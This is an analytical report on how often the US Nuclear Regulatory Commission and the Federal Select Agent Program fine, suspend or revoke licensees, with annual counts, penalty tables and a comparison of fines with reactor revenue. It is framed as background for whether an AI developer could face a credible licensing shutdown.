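# How often nuclear and select-agent regulators suspend, fine or shut down licensees, and whether an AI developer could face a credible shutdown threat

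## What the NRC and the Federal Select Agent Program can do to a licensee

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear reactors and the use of radioactive materials. The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) registers laboratories that hold select agents, the pathogens and toxins that US law lists as a severe threat to people, animals or plants. Under both regimes, companies and institutions need the government's permission to do dangerous work, and the government can withdraw it. People who want governments to license the most advanced AI systems often cite the two agencies as models. The comparison relies on the agencies' power to stop a licensee's work, which they seldom use. Whether a regulator could credibly hold the same power over an AI company on which much of the economy relies depends partly on what these two agencies may lawfully do, and on what terms.

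### Who holds a licence, and what it permits

The NRC (2026) counted 95 power reactors in the assessments it issued in March 2026, including Palisades in Michigan, which had regained operational status but not yet restarted. Users of radioactive material, such as hospitals, universities, fuel fabricators and industrial radiographers, are far more numerous. The NRC does not oversee all of them, because a state can sign an agreement with the agency to take over the licensing of radioactive materials within its borders. Connecticut became the fortieth such "Agreement State" in 2025, and Indiana became the forty-first in September 2026. The NRC's enforcement figures therefore leave out the many licensees that states regulate.

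A licence lets its holder possess and use particular material, or run a particular plant, on stated conditions. A licensee that meets those conditions is presumed to provide "adequate protection" of the public, the NRC's basic legal standard. The NRC's Enforcement Policy (2025) allows the agency to let a licensee keep operating out of compliance where the risk is small. The agency may also demand immediate action, up to a shutdown, if a breach is so serious that protection is no longer adequate, or if it came from a failure of controls so significant that it casts doubt on the licensee's ability to provide protection at all. On the second ground, the agency can shut down a plant because it has lost confidence in the company, even if the equipment at issue is a small part of the plant.

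FSAP is a joint programme of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, in the health department, and the Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS), in the agriculture department. It had 230 registered entities at the end of 2024. Each registration covers only named agents, rooms and principal investigators, so a laboratory that moves an approved pathogen into an unregistered room has broken the rules even if nothing escapes. Each entity must also have a responsible official who answers for compliance.

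### How the NRC grades a violation

The NRC has two systems for grading violations. One, which it calls traditional enforcement, applies to hospitals, radiographers, fuel plants and some reactor cases, and assigns each violation a severity level. Level I covers violations that had or could have had serious safety or security consequences, such as a safety system failing when it was needed in an emergency. Level II covers significant consequences and Level III moderate ones. Level IV covers violations of more than minor concern with little or no potential consequence. Licensees must also fix minor violations, which rank below Level IV, but the NRC takes no enforcement action over them.

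Most violations at power reactors go through the Reactor Oversight Process instead, which the NRC introduced in 2000. Inspectors give each finding a colour according to its risk: green for very low significance, white for low to moderate, yellow for substantial and red for high. The NRC (2026) deleted these descriptions but kept the colours in the revision of its Enforcement Policy that took effect on 27 February 2026. The change was meant to stop people confusing the inspection programme with the enforcement programme, according to *SECY-24-0009 Explained* (2025) by the law firm Morgan Lewis.

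The two are easy to confuse, because a white, yellow or red finding counts as escalated enforcement (the NRC's category for its more serious actions) but normally carries no fine. One reason is that a colour measures how much risk a lapse added, and the lapse need not be illegal. The NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report* for 2024 notes that a finding may concern a plant's failure to meet a standard it set for itself. The other reason is that the NRC responds to these findings with more inspection. Findings help to place each reactor in one of five categories, listed in Nuclear News' *2025 annual assessments out for U.S. reactors* (2026) as Licensee Response, Regulatory Response, Degraded Cornerstone, Degraded Performance and Unacceptable Performance. A reactor in the first category gets the baseline inspection programme. Each later category brings more oversight, and a reactor in the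 fifth has to shut down to address its problems. No reactor was in the third, fourth or fifth category for 2025.

The NRC can still assign a reactor violation a severity level in the traditional way and consider a fine when the violation is wilful, obstructs the NRC's oversight, has no accompanying coloured finding, or has actual consequences, such as a radiation release above the limits. Such fines are rare enough that no reactor licensee faced a proposed one in 2025, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Annual Enforcement Report Shows Slight Decline in Escalated Enforcement Actions* (2026).

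On 25 March 2026 the NRC's commissioners voted to streamline the oversight process for reactors. Together with earlier changes and others proposed for security inspections, the vote cuts baseline inspection hours by 38%, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Oversight Process*. The commissioners also approved new screening criteria that will reduce the number of documented green findings, those of very low significance (Morgan Lewis, *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process*, 2026). A drop in green findings after 2026 will therefore be weak evidence that plants have improved.

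### From a notice to an order

A notice of violation is the NRC's formal written finding that a licensee broke a binding requirement. The licensee normally has to reply with the reasons for the violation, what it has done and will do to correct it, and when it will be back in full compliance. The agency usually doesn't issue a notice for Level IV violations and green findings. If the licensee has put the problem into an adequate corrective action programme and the violation was not wilful, inspectors record a "noncited violation", which requires no reply.

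A civil penalty is a fine that the NRC imposes without a criminal conviction. The NRC considers one for every violation at Levels I to III. For a first non-wilful Level III violation in about two years, the licensee normally pays nothing if its correction was prompt and comprehensive, and the base amount if not. For a repeat offender, a wilful violation or any violation at Level I or II, the agency also considers whether the licensee deserves credit for finding the problem. A licensee that earns credit for both finding and correcting the problem normally pays nothing, one that earns credit for only one of these pays the base amount, and one that earns neither pays double the base amount. Officials can depart from the result at their discretion, and the policy directs them to consider doing so for Levels I and II. Without that discretion, even a Level I violation could cost a licensee nothing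 if it found and fixed the problem itself.

The base amount varies with the type of licensee. These figures follow from the August 2025 edition of the policy, under which Level II costs 80% of the Level I amount and Level III costs 50%:

| Licensee | Level I | Level II | Level III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power reactor | $360,000 | $288,000 | $180,000 |
| Fuel fabricator with the more sensitive nuclear material | $180,000 | $144,000 | $90,000 |
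| Industrial radiographer | $36,000 | $28,800 | $18,000 |
| Hospital, university or other small user | $18,000 | $14,400 | $9,000 |

Federal law also caps these penalties. The NRC's *Adjustment of Civil Penalties for Inflation for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 1 June, kept the maximum at $372,240 per violation per day. Congress requires a yearly adjustment for inflation, but the White House budget office told all executive agencies to cancel the 2026 increase because the 2025 government shutdown had left the Bureau of Labor Statistics without the October price data used in the formula. Because of the cap, the doubling rule has little effect on a Level I penalty against a reactor, adding at most $12,240 to the base.

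The NRC may fine a licensee separately for each day a violation lasts if the violation is Level III or more severe and the licensee knew of it and had a clear chance to prevent or correct it. At the maximum daily fine, a 30-day violation would come to about $11.2 million. But staff must consult the commissioners before proposing daily fines, and may set the daily amount well below the maximum.

Under the NRC's enforcement policy, a fine should not be so large that it puts a licensee out of business or impairs its ability to work safely. The policy provides for suspending or ending licensed work through orders instead, so a larger fine does not bring a licensee closer to a shutdown.

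A confirmatory order falls between a fine and a compulsory order, and binds the licensee to terms it has agreed to. It usually follows mediation, which the NRC can offer before it decides on a sanction, after it issues a notice or proposes a fine, or after it imposes a fine. Mediation is not available for coloured reactor findings. In a settlement, the agency typically seeks broader corrective action than it could get through a notice and a fine, and gives up something in return. The NRC describes a typical settlement from June 2024 with Curium, a maker of medical isotopes. A shipping cask had left a shielded cell with a highly contaminated component inside, and contamination had spread across the site. Curium agreed to wide-ranging changes in its procedures, and the NRC dropped ten apparent violations and did not impose a fine. The NRC also uses a less formal confirmatory action letter,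 which records a licensee's commitments and can include a promise to stay shut until the NRC is satisfied. The letter is not an order, but the agency expects licensees to keep their commitments and will consider an order if they do not.

The NRC can issue an ordinary order without the licensee's agreement. It can modify, suspend or revoke a licence, or direct a licensee to stop a particular activity. A plant under a shutdown order must stop operating but keeps its licence. The agency can also bar individuals from licensed work. A licensee normally gets the chance of a hearing before an order takes effect, but the NRC can make the order effective immediately if public health, safety or interest or the common defence and security requires it, or if the violation was wilful.

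The policy makes it somewhat harder to stop a reactor and gives some relief to one that has already stopped. Staff must consult the commissioners before taking any action affecting operations that requires them to weigh the safety or security implications of not operating against the hazards of continuing. They can also issue a notice of enforcement discretion, which lets a reactor temporarily depart from a licence condition when strict compliance would force a change in the plant's operating state with no safety benefit. For a plant already in a long shutdown, the NRC may waive notices and fines for many of the older violations that the licensee finds during repairs, so the licensee risks less by searching thoroughly for faults.

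### What FSAP can do to a laboratory

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) can stop a laboratory from operating but cannot fine it. Its *Severity Spectrum of Inspection Departures and Enforcement Actions* classifies breaches, or "departures", as low, moderate or serious. For most departures, the laboratory receives an inspection report and corrects the faults, and FSAP takes no further action. If faults recur, FSAP may monitor the corrections more closely and inspect again.

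When several serious, moderate or repeated departures suggest that a laboratory's whole compliance system has failed, FSAP sends it a letter offering an "opportunity to show cause". The laboratory can then either resolve all the departures within 30 days of receiving the inspection report or enter a corrective action plan, for which FSAP sets a timetable and the laboratory reports its progress regularly. The plan is voluntary, but 30 days may be very short for a laboratory with systemic failings. A laboratory that enters the plan and doesn't keep to it risks suspension.

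An immediate action is a limited stop that can cover a single agent, researcher or room. It applies when a serious departure from requirements creates a danger that the laboratory can remove by immediately halting one activity or changing a practice. Most of FSAP's examples are physical faults, such as exhaust filters that failed certification, a high-containment room without inward airflow, and a broken autoclave.

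A full suspension requires more than an immediate action does. The departure must present an imminent danger to the safety of people, animals or plants, to animal or plant products, or to the security of the agents. The suspension covers the entire entity, and FSAP communicates it through a "cease and desist letter". All work with select agents must end, although the laboratory may keep its stocks in secure storage. Sometimes the choice between the two measures depends on how widespread the problem is. FSAP's examples point to an immediate action if one principal investigator handles agents in unregistered space, and to suspension if more than one does. Its other examples of grounds for suspension include a laboratory-acquired infection, a release beyond secondary containment, the lack of a responsible official and an unjustified refusal to admit inspectors. The last two fit "imminent danger"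 only loosely, but FSAP seems to presume that a laboratory is dangerous if it cannot be inspected or has nobody in charge of compliance.

Revocation depends as much on the entity's character as on the hazard. FSAP revokes a registration when it finds that an entity threatens people, animals or plants because it is unwilling or unable to meet the regulations, or that it cannot keep the agents secure even in storage. The programme's examples include giving a false address on the registration form and repeatedly shipping select agents to unregistered recipients without authorisation.

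FSAP must refer cases to other bodies for fines and prosecutions. Its health side refers cases to the health department's Office of Inspector General, and its agriculture side to the investigative and enforcement office of APHIS, with a recommendation to seek civil penalties. It refers suspected crimes, such as knowingly transferring an agent to someone unregistered or submitting a false document, to the FBI. FSAP refers every suspension to an outside body and may refer an immediate action. In an undated summary of its options, FSAP lists the maximum civil penalty as $250,000 per violation for an individual and $500,000 for an entity. The inflation law that governs the NRC's maximum also applies to other federal agencies, so the current maximums are probably higher.

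### Three questions about the record

A sanction can be judged by how often an agency uses it, how much it harms the licensee, and whether licensees fear it. Measuring even the frequency depends on definitions. An undated FSAP summary describes a suspension as either complete or partial, but its severity spectrum mostly calls a partial suspension an immediate action, so a count of suspensions can change with the label. The NRC counts a confirmatory order among its orders, although it may not stop any activity. A $9,000 fine may trouble a hospital less than the publicity, while a month without permission to work could ruin a laboratory's experiments. Fear is the hardest to observe, because an agency may have almost no shutdowns to report whether everyone believes its threat or nobody does.

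## The NRC's record of fines and orders

In 2025 the NRC took 71 escalated enforcement actions, including 56 notices of violation without a fine and 12 with proposed fines, according to Morgan Lewis. The proposed fines totalled $203,400, and none was against a reactor licensee. In its *Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2024*, the NRC counted 73 escalated actions, including 14 notices with proposed fines totalling $188,000, again none against a reactor. Five of the 2024 actions were orders, none of which suspended or revoked a licence.

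### The annual counts

The table covers the years since 2018 except 2023. The figures up to 2022 come from the NRC's *Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2022*, in which the agency corrected some earlier counts. For example, it first reported 61 actions for 2020 and later raised the number to 63.

| Year | Escalated actions | Fines proposed | Total proposed | Suspension orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
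| 2018 | 45 | 11 | $459,850 | 0 |
| 2019 | 57 | 9 | $630,750 | 1 |
| 2020 | 63 | 14 | $1,586,413 | 2 |
| 2021 | 60 | 19 | $664,750 | 0 |
| 2022 | 73 | 18 | $283,100 | 0 |
| 2024 | 73 | 14 | $188,000 | 0 |
| 2025 | 71 | 12 | $203,400 | not itemised |

The NRC took 63 enforcement actions in 2023. Morgan Lewis gives a five-year average of $311,400 in proposed fines, which implies about $218,000 for 2023.

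The NRC used to act more often. It averaged 122 escalated actions a year from 2008 to 2012 (*Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2012*), 82 from 2013 to 2017 (*Enforcement Program Annual Report Calendar Year 2017*), and 60 from 2018 to 2022. The first period includes an unusually high total of 157 in 2008, when inspectors were checking whether users of radioactive material had adopted new security controls. States have also taken over some of the NRC's materials licensees. Even so, a fall of half is large, and the recovery since 2022 has reversed only a little of it.

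Reactor operators receive more escalated actions than any other single group, but smaller licensees together receive far more than they do. Of the 298 escalated actions from 2018 to 2022, 55 were against reactor operators. Another 44 were against users of gauges containing radioactive sources, 31 against radiographers, who use radiation to look for flaws in welds and pipes, and 28 against hospitals. Most of the rest involved individuals, distributors, universities and importers or exporters.

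Most of the fines are small too. The 14 fines of 2024 came from 11 cases, and the NRC proposed $9,000 in seven of them. The recipients included Yale-New Haven Hospital, a West Virginia mining company and a Michigan engineering firm. The largest fine, $45,000, was against International Isotopes, an Idaho company that had broken the rules on importing and transferring nuclear material. In January 2025 the NRC proposed fining Paramount Builders $9,000 for using radioactive material for purposes its licence did not authorise. The same notice listed ten lesser violations in the company's radiation safety programme.

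Licensees do not always pay what the NRC proposes. From 2018 to 2022 the agency proposed about $3.6 million in fines and collected about $2.2 million. Some of the gap arises because a licensee may pay in a later year or in instalments over several years. The NRC also reduces or drops some fines at its discretion or as part of a settlement.

### Suspensions and revocations

The NRC issued three suspension orders in 2018 to 2022 and 2024, one in 2019 and two in 2020. It apparently revoked no licences, since the categories in its 2018 to 2022 breakdown account for every order and none of them is for revocations. The five orders in 2024 were three mediated settlements, an order imposing a $17,500 fine on a company in Puerto Rico, and a three-year ban on a radiography manager who had deliberately sent a radiographer to work without the required second person.

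The breakdown doesn't show what kind of licensee received the three suspensions, but they probably did not involve power reactors. Between 2016 and 2022 the NRC gave no reactor a finding worse than white, the second-least serious of its four colours, and suspending a plant with that record would have been drastic. Small users of radioactive material are more likely recipients.

This count covers only six years. The NRC's *Office of Enforcement Annual Reports* go back to fiscal year 1998, so it leaves out 1998 to 2017, 2023 and 2025. In 2012, the NRC issued 19 orders, of which seven barred individuals from licensed work and eleven came out of mediation, which seems to leave one order of any other kind. The agency includes security violations in its statistics but doesn't describe most of them. In 2012, it withheld 29 of its 111 escalated actions from the public because they involved security.

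The NRC appears never to have revoked a power reactor's operating licence as a punishment. The six years of counts contain no such case, but they cannot rule one out, because the government was licensing reactors decades before 1998.

The NRC has ordered plants to shut down, most famously Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania in 1987. It has also kept plants shut through confirmatory action letters, which it does not classify as escalated actions. A reactor could therefore stay idle for a year under such a letter without adding to the count of suspensions.

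### Why there are so few fines

Users of radioactive material usually avoid fines, mainly because the policy is lenient towards a first non-wilful Level III violation that the licensee corrects. In 2024 the NRC sent them 33 escalated notices without a fine and 14 with one, so about seven in ten notices carried no fine. All eleven cases that led to fines were at Level III. Fines for more serious violations can also be modest. In 2017 the NRC proposed a $22,400 fine against Qal-Tek Associates for a Level II violation of the rules on transporting radioactive material.

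Under the colour system, most violations at reactors do not lead to fines. The NRC issued seven escalated notices to reactor licensees in 2024. Four accompanied white findings, and the other three were for Level III violations that the NRC could have fined but did not. One of those three concerned the Hatch plant in Georgia, where a senior radiation protection technician had falsified records of radiation and contamination surveys.

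The size of an NRC fine can be a poor guide to the seriousness of a finding. In 2012 the NRC issued a notice of violation to the Fort Calhoun reactor in Nebraska for three red findings, the most serious kind, but fined a hospital, Avera McKennan, for a single Level II violation. Fort Calhoun was already shut and under a special oversight regime for plants with serious performance problems, so comparing fines alone would give the false impression that the NRC had treated the hospital more harshly.

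Wilful violations are one of the few reasons a reactor company can still be fined. The NRC's investigators closed 62 investigations in fiscal year 2025, most of them into operating reactors, according to the agency's *Office of Investigations Annual Report Fiscal Year 2025*. But in 2024 the office substantiated wilfulness in only nine cases and failed to substantiate it in 41, and only one of that year's 14 fines involved a wilful violation.

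Mediation removes some of the remaining fines. In all three settlements of 2024, the NRC agreed not to cite the apparent violations or impose a fine. Two of the companies were Curium, the isotope maker that contaminated its site, and Mistras Group, whose case concerned the wilful falsification of calibration certificates for test equipment used at nuclear plants. It is striking that a case of deliberate falsification could end without a citation, because the NRC relies on licensees and their suppliers to tell it the truth and may treat a wilful violation as worse than an accidental one. Mistras did accept binding commitments in exchange.

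The NRC issued 21 confirmatory orders from 2018 to 2022, and only two of them included a fine. One of the 2022 orders went to the National Institute of Standards and Technology, whose research reactor had exceeded the temperature limit for its fuel cladding and damaged a fuel element. If the NRC had instead proposed a fine in each of the 19 cases without one, it would have proposed about 18 fines a year rather than 14. Mediation therefore accounts for some of the scarcity of fines, but the rules on first offences and colour-coded findings probably account for more.

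A settlement also doesn't protect a company from fines in other cases. TMIA's *NRC Proposes $72,000 Civil Penalty Against Missouri-based Company*, an undated repost of an NRC news release, describes a proposed fine against Curium for failures involving worker doses, waste, radiation surveys, labelling and audits. Avera McKennan, the hospital fined in 2012, settled two further apparent violations with the NRC through mediation ten years later. One hospital's record is not enough to support a general claim about whether fines prevent later violations.

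Reactor fines may have fallen when the colour system began in 2000, but the size of any fall is hard to establish because the annual reports start only about two years earlier. Reactor fines did continue after the change. The NRC's largest fine, over the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, dates from 2005. In 2012 the agency issued two reactor fines totalling $280,000, two-thirds of all the money it proposed in fines that year. Reactors also accounted for a substantial share of the totals from 2018 to 2021 and help to explain the peak of almost $1.6 million in 2020. They faced no fines in 2022, 2024 or 2025. With so few cases, one or two reactor fines can multiply a year's total, so the dollar amounts are a poor guide to how strict the agency was in any given year.

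Under a 2015 law, the NRC (2016) raised the maximum fine from $140,000 to $280,469 per violation per day, and later inflation adjustments brought it to the present $372,240. The maximum is now more than two and a half times what it was in 2012, but in most recent years the NRC has fined reactors less than it did then.

### A maximum fine in hours of electricity sales

A 1,000-megawatt reactor at full power produces 24,000 megawatt-hours of electricity a day. At an illustrative price of $40 per megawatt-hour, that electricity sells for $960,000, or $40,000 an hour. The maximum fine for one violation on one day equals a little over nine hours of sales.

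Prices vary by region, season and contract. At $60 per megawatt-hour, the reactor earns the same amount in about six hours, and at $80 in under five. Most fines would be below the maximum. The base fine for a Level III violation at a power reactor is $180,000, or four and a half hours of sales at $40 per megawatt-hour. The fines the NRC proposed in 2025 against licensees of every kind totaled about five hours of one reactor's sales.

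Stopping the reactor for 30 days would forfeit $28.8 million in sales at $40 per megawatt-hour, about 77 times the maximum fine for a single day's violation. The owner would save some fuel but would still have to pay its staff and maintain the plant. Even if the NRC took the unusual step of imposing the maximum fine every day for a month, an owner that kept the reactor running would keep about 61% of its sales revenue after the fines. An owner that could choose between shutting down and paying would often do better financially to pay.

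The maximum fine is larger relative to profit than to sales. If the plant clears $10 per megawatt-hour after its costs, the fine equals about 37 hours of profit, which a plant manager would notice. A fine also attracts publicity, and the violation behind it can bring extra inspections, but these effects don't depend much on the amount. A large utility could treat the fine itself as a minor expense. Almost all of the financial threat in the NRC's powers comes from its ability to keep a plant from running.

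### What the counts can and cannot show

The NRC believes the high proportion of notices without fines shows that most licensees identify and correct violations themselves, which is one of the aims of its enforcement programme. Notices without fines made up about 64% of escalated actions from 2018 to 2022, 74% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, so by that measure licensees have been improving.

Under the NRC's own rules, the proportion of notices issued without a fine is doubtful evidence that licensees correct their own faults, although the agency treats it as such. A first offender can escape a fine even if an NRC inspector found the violation, so the absence of a fine shows that the licensee fixed the problem, not who noticed it. For reactor findings graded by colour, it doesn't show even that. In November 2024 the NRC issued a notice without a fine to the Tennessee Valley Authority for a white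 finding at its Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, where it had broken the requirement on corrective action. That notice counts towards the proportion issued without a fine.

The NRC's performance ratings support its confidence in reactors better than the scarcity of fines does. For 2025, it placed 90 of the 95 reactors in its top category and the other five in the second. The NRC credits licensees with skill at finding and fixing problems, but Nuclear News reported that one of the five, Hope Creek in New Jersey, was in the second category because its operator had failed to identify and correct water getting into the lubricating oil of an emergency diesel generator.

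Critics have seen the same restraint as tolerance of safety problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a nonprofit that has long monitored nuclear safety, examined 14 special inspections that the NRC carried out at 12 plants in 2012. *UCS's Third Annual Review Finds NRC Still Inconsistent in Maintaining Nuclear Plant Safety* (2013) concluded that many of the significant lapses happened because plant owners, and often the NRC, had tolerated known problems or failed to address them adequately. In 2012 the NRC took 111 escalated actions, issued three red findings and fined two reactor licensees. The numbers have been lower since, which would hardly reassure anyone who found the agency too tolerant then.

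The counts cannot settle this disagreement. A violation is counted only if an inspector or the licensee finds it, the NRC rates it as serious enough, and the agency then chooses a notice or an order over a milder response. Better-run plants would reduce the number of fines, but so would fewer inspections, a higher threshold for seriousness, or more frequent use of milder responses.

The pandemic showed how much the number of recorded violations depends on inspection effort. In 2020 the NRC reduced its presence at licensees' sites and let inspectors complete only the minimum number of samples. After normal inspections resumed, the number of lesser violations per reactor rose in all four of its regions. In the region with the highest rate, it rose from 7.1 in 2020 to 11.1 in 2024. The NRC thinks the return of its inspectors likely explains the increase. If so, the 2020 figure was lower partly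 because the agency inspected less.

Inspections fell short again in 2025, this time because of the government shutdown. In *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025*, Aird (2026) rated the completion of baseline inspections red, the worst rating on the NRC's internal scale, and expected it to return to green in 2026. Escalated actions involving reactors still rose, from 18 or 19 in 2024 (the NRC gives both figures) to 23 in 2025. These totals include actions against individual workers as well as companies, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the plants performed worse.

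Political pressure is changing how closely the NRC inspects reactors. The ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the deployment of nuclear power, required the agency to look for savings in its inspections. In May 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14300 directed it to revise its oversight of reactors to "reduce unnecessary burdens and be responsive to credible risks", according to the NRC's *Semiannual Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties*. NRC staff sent the commissioners their first recommendations in June 2025, and the vote to cut baseline inspection hours followed in March 2026.

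The NRC can close an issue raised by an inspector without determining whether it is a violation, provided the issue has very low safety significance. It used to do this only when it was unclear whether the issue fell within the terms of the plant's licence. Since 28 May 2025, it can also do so when it is unclear whether the plant has met a regulatory requirement. The change is meant to save effort on trivial matters, and these issues would rarely have led to fines. But some that would once have ended as minor violations will no longer appear in the violation counts.

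The revision of the Enforcement Policy that took effect in February 2026 began as a staff initiative, not with the executive order, and the NRC had put it out for public comment in December 2020. Comments came from a consultancy, the industry's trade association and Louisiana Energy Services, a uranium enrichment company that the NRC had proposed to fine in 2017. The revision included changes to several of the examples that staff use to assign severity levels to violations by reactor operators, fuel plants and users of radioactive material. The same violation might therefore receive a different severity level in 2026 than in 2025, making a fine more or less likely.

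The NRC also planned to look for ways in 2025 to streamline its decisions on escalated cases under traditional enforcement, in particular by giving its regional offices more authority over them. That year the Midwestern office accounted for 31 of the 71 escalated actions and the Southeastern office for two, partly because the Southeastern office does not handle materials users.

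## The select-agent program's record of suspensions and referrals

The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) suspends laboratories more readily than the NRC suspends licensees. FSAP suspended eight laboratories across 2015, 2016, 2017, 2023 and 2024, and had no more than 291 registered at the end of any of those years. The NRC, which oversees far more licensees, issued three suspension orders in the six years counted above. But all eight FSAP suspensions came before 2018. In 2024, FSAP carried out 196 inspections and suspended no laboratories.

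### The annual figures

FSAP's yearly statistics begin with 2015, and the table leaves out 2018 to 2022. For each year, the table counts only laboratories that entered a corrective action plan or suspension that year, not those already in one.

| Year | Registered entities | Inspections | Corrective action plans | Suspensions | Revocations | Referrals for fines | FBI notifications |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
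| 2015 | 291 | 216 | 6 | 3 | none reported | 4 | 16 |
| 2016 | 276 | 181 | 5 | 3 | none reported | 3 | 12 |
| 2017 | 263 | 169 | 1 | 2 | none reported | 7 | 18 |
| 2023 | 226 | 197 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 16 |
| 2024 | 230 | 196 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 14 |
| Total | 1,286 | 959 | 13 | 8 | 1 | 16 | 76 |

Because the number of laboratories changes, the fairest comparison is a rate per entity-year, meaning one entity registered for one year. The year-end counts add up to 1,286 entity-years (291 + 276 + 263 + 226 + 230). FSAP's eight suspensions come to 0.62 per 100 entity-years, or about one laboratory in 160 in an average year.

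The suspension rate fell from 0.96 per 100 entity-years in 2015 to 2017 (8 ÷ 830) to zero in 2023 and 2024 (0 ÷ 456). If every entity-year had carried the same risk, the chance of all eight suspensions falling in the first three years would have been about 3% (830 ÷ 1,286 to the eighth power), so luck is a poor explanation for the drop.

FSAP suspended at least one entity in the missing years, 2018–2022: USAMRIID, the Army's infectious-disease institute, in 2019. FSAP had 263 registered entities at the end of 2017 and 234 at the end of 2022, so those five years add roughly 1,200 entity-years. If USAMRIID's was the only suspension in that period, the rate for the whole decade was about 0.36 per 100 entity-years. If FSAP continued to suspend entities at its 2015–2017 rate through 2022, the rate for the decade was about 0.8.

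Fewer inspections do not explain the drop, because FSAP made 0.68 inspections per registered entity in 2015–2017 and 0.86 in 2023–2024. But the later inspections may have been narrower. Of the 196 inspections in 2024, 141 were mainly verification inspections, which cover the parts of a laboratory's registration most likely to have problems, and 24 were mainly full reviews for renewal.

FSAP also used milder measures less often. New corrective action plans fell from 12 in the first three years to one in the last two, and referrals for fines fell from 14 to two. Only notifications to the FBI held steady, at about 15 a year. These are close to automatic because FSAP passes on every reported loss and security problem, while the other measures depend more on officials' judgement.

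Sanctions may have fallen because laboratories became safer. Registered entities reported 108 releases in 2017 and 83 in 2024. A release is an accident that exposes a worker or lets an agent past the first barrier, such as a safety cabinet. Reported releases per laboratory fell by about 12%, much less than sanctions did, and the figures depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. The weakest laboratories may also have left the programme, or FSAP may have become slower to punish.

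The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) suspended three laboratories in 2015 (FSAP 2016). Two of the suspensions followed incidents. One laboratory had failed to kill its samples properly and had shipped live agent to many unsuspecting recipients in the United States and abroad. At another, an agent had escaped containment and infected laboratory animals. FSAP suspended the third laboratory for failing to secure its agents, keep track of its stocks and train its staff, which put its workers in imminent danger. None of the laboratories appealed.

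The Federal Select Agent Program does not publish how long suspensions last, but some last for months. Two suspensions from 2016 were still in effect when the program suspended two more laboratories in 2017. A typical corrective action plan takes six to nine months.

The single revocation was in 2023, against a commercial laboratory that had failed to comply with the regulations. The Federal Select Agent Program did not name the company or describe the failures. It suspended nobody that year, so any suspension of the company before the revocation began in an earlier year.

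The Federal Select Agent Program (FSAP) issued 164 final inspection reports in 2025, seven of them for inspections made in 2024. Another 12 reports, on December inspections, were still pending at the end of the year. These figures, from FSAP's data on how quickly it processes reports, imply about 169 inspections in 2025, down from 196. A lapse in government funding limited the program's work for 43 days. FSAP also sent two laboratories immediate-action observations, which it uses for violations too urgent to wait for the final report.

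### The first twelve years

FSAP began work in 2003 but issued no annual report until 2016. The Cleveland broadcaster WKYC reported that a White House directive of October 2015, which cited USA Today's reporting, had set a deadline for the first report. Most public information about the earlier years comes from USA Today's reporting and the health department inspector general's testimony to Congress in July 2015.

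CDC and the inspector general together disclosed about $2.4 million in fines since 2003, five laboratory suspensions and two expulsions from the programme. They gave different totals for referrals, 79 and 68, which cannot be reconciled without a public list of the laboratories referred. One count may include repeat referrals that the other merges, or cases that CDC had sent but the inspector general had not yet logged.

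The fines were small. They totaled $2.4 million, an average of about $30,000 per referral if there were 79 referrals and $35,000 if there were 68, against a legal maximum of $500,000 per violation for an entity. Over twelve years, that comes to about $200,000 a year, close to the total fines the NRC proposed in 2025.

Suspensions were also rarer before 2015. There were five in about twelve years, compared with eight in the three years from 2015. The five may include some of the 2015 suspensions in the table, so the two figures can't be added. The increase began in the year the Defense Department admitted that one of its laboratories had shipped live anthrax bacteria by mistake, which led to congressional hearings and several reviews of the programme. FSAP may have been reacting to that pressure as much as to conditions in the laboratories.

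The best evidence on this period is *CDC Generally Met Its Inspection Goals for the Federal Select Agent Program* (2017), a review by the health department's Office of Inspector General (HHS OIG) that covers only CDC's side of the program from 2013 to 2015. CDC suspended one laboratory in 2013, none in 2014 and three in 2015, and all four had their registrations back by May 2017. It revoked no registrations in those years, so if the two expulsions were CDC's, they probably happened before 2013.

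### From an inspection to a fine

A case normally starts with an inspection or a laboratory's own report of an accident. Inspectors brief the laboratory's managers at the end of the visit. FSAP's staff then decide which rules the laboratory broke and how serious each breach was, consulting lawyers if needed. They aim to send the final report within 30 business days, or within 10 for a violation that needs urgent action.

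Staff at the Federal Select Agent Program next decide whether to refer the case to HHS OIG or to investigators at APHIS, who investigate again and decide independently whether a fine is due. The programme refers every laboratory it suspends, but it can also refer a laboratory without withdrawing any of its permission to work. Two of the four referrals in 2015 concerned laboratories where select agents had repeatedly been found in unregistered places.

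Very few faults get that far. In its 500 inspections from 2013 to 2015, CDC recorded 8,111 "observations", or possible breaches of the rules. It found at least two at every one of its 275 registered entities, and the median was 22. Yet it took formal action against only 40 entities, or about one in seven. HHS OIG counted 70 such actions:

| CDC's formal actions, 2013–2015 | Number | Outcome by May 2017 |
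|---|---|---|
| Referral to the programme's agricultural side | 25 | All closed with no further action |
| Referral to the FBI | 19 | All closed with no further action |
| Referral to HHS OIG for a possible fine | 6 | Five closed, one open |
| Corrective action plan | 16 | 12 completed by December 2016 |
| Suspension | 4 | All reinstated |

Of the 50 referrals, 44 (88%) ended without a penalty. At most six (12%) could have produced a fine, and the inspector general did not report how the five closed cases ended. FSAP referred one laboratory in 2023, for failings in management oversight, security, training and records, and another in 2024, over its inventory and records. Its annual reports do not give the outcome of either case.

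Fines are slow as well as rare. All four of the 2015 referrals were still under investigation when FSAP published its report in June 2016, and FSAP did not refer the third laboratory suspended in 2015 until 2016. A suspension stops work at once, but a fine may come after the laboratory has fixed its faults and reopened, so it can do little to speed up the repairs.

### Federal laboratories

The federal government runs many of the laboratories that FSAP regulates. In 2024 federal agencies held 31 of the 230 registrations, or 13%. They also accounted for 30% of the approvals for people to handle select agents and five of the eight entities with maximum-containment laboratories, which are built for the most dangerous pathogens.

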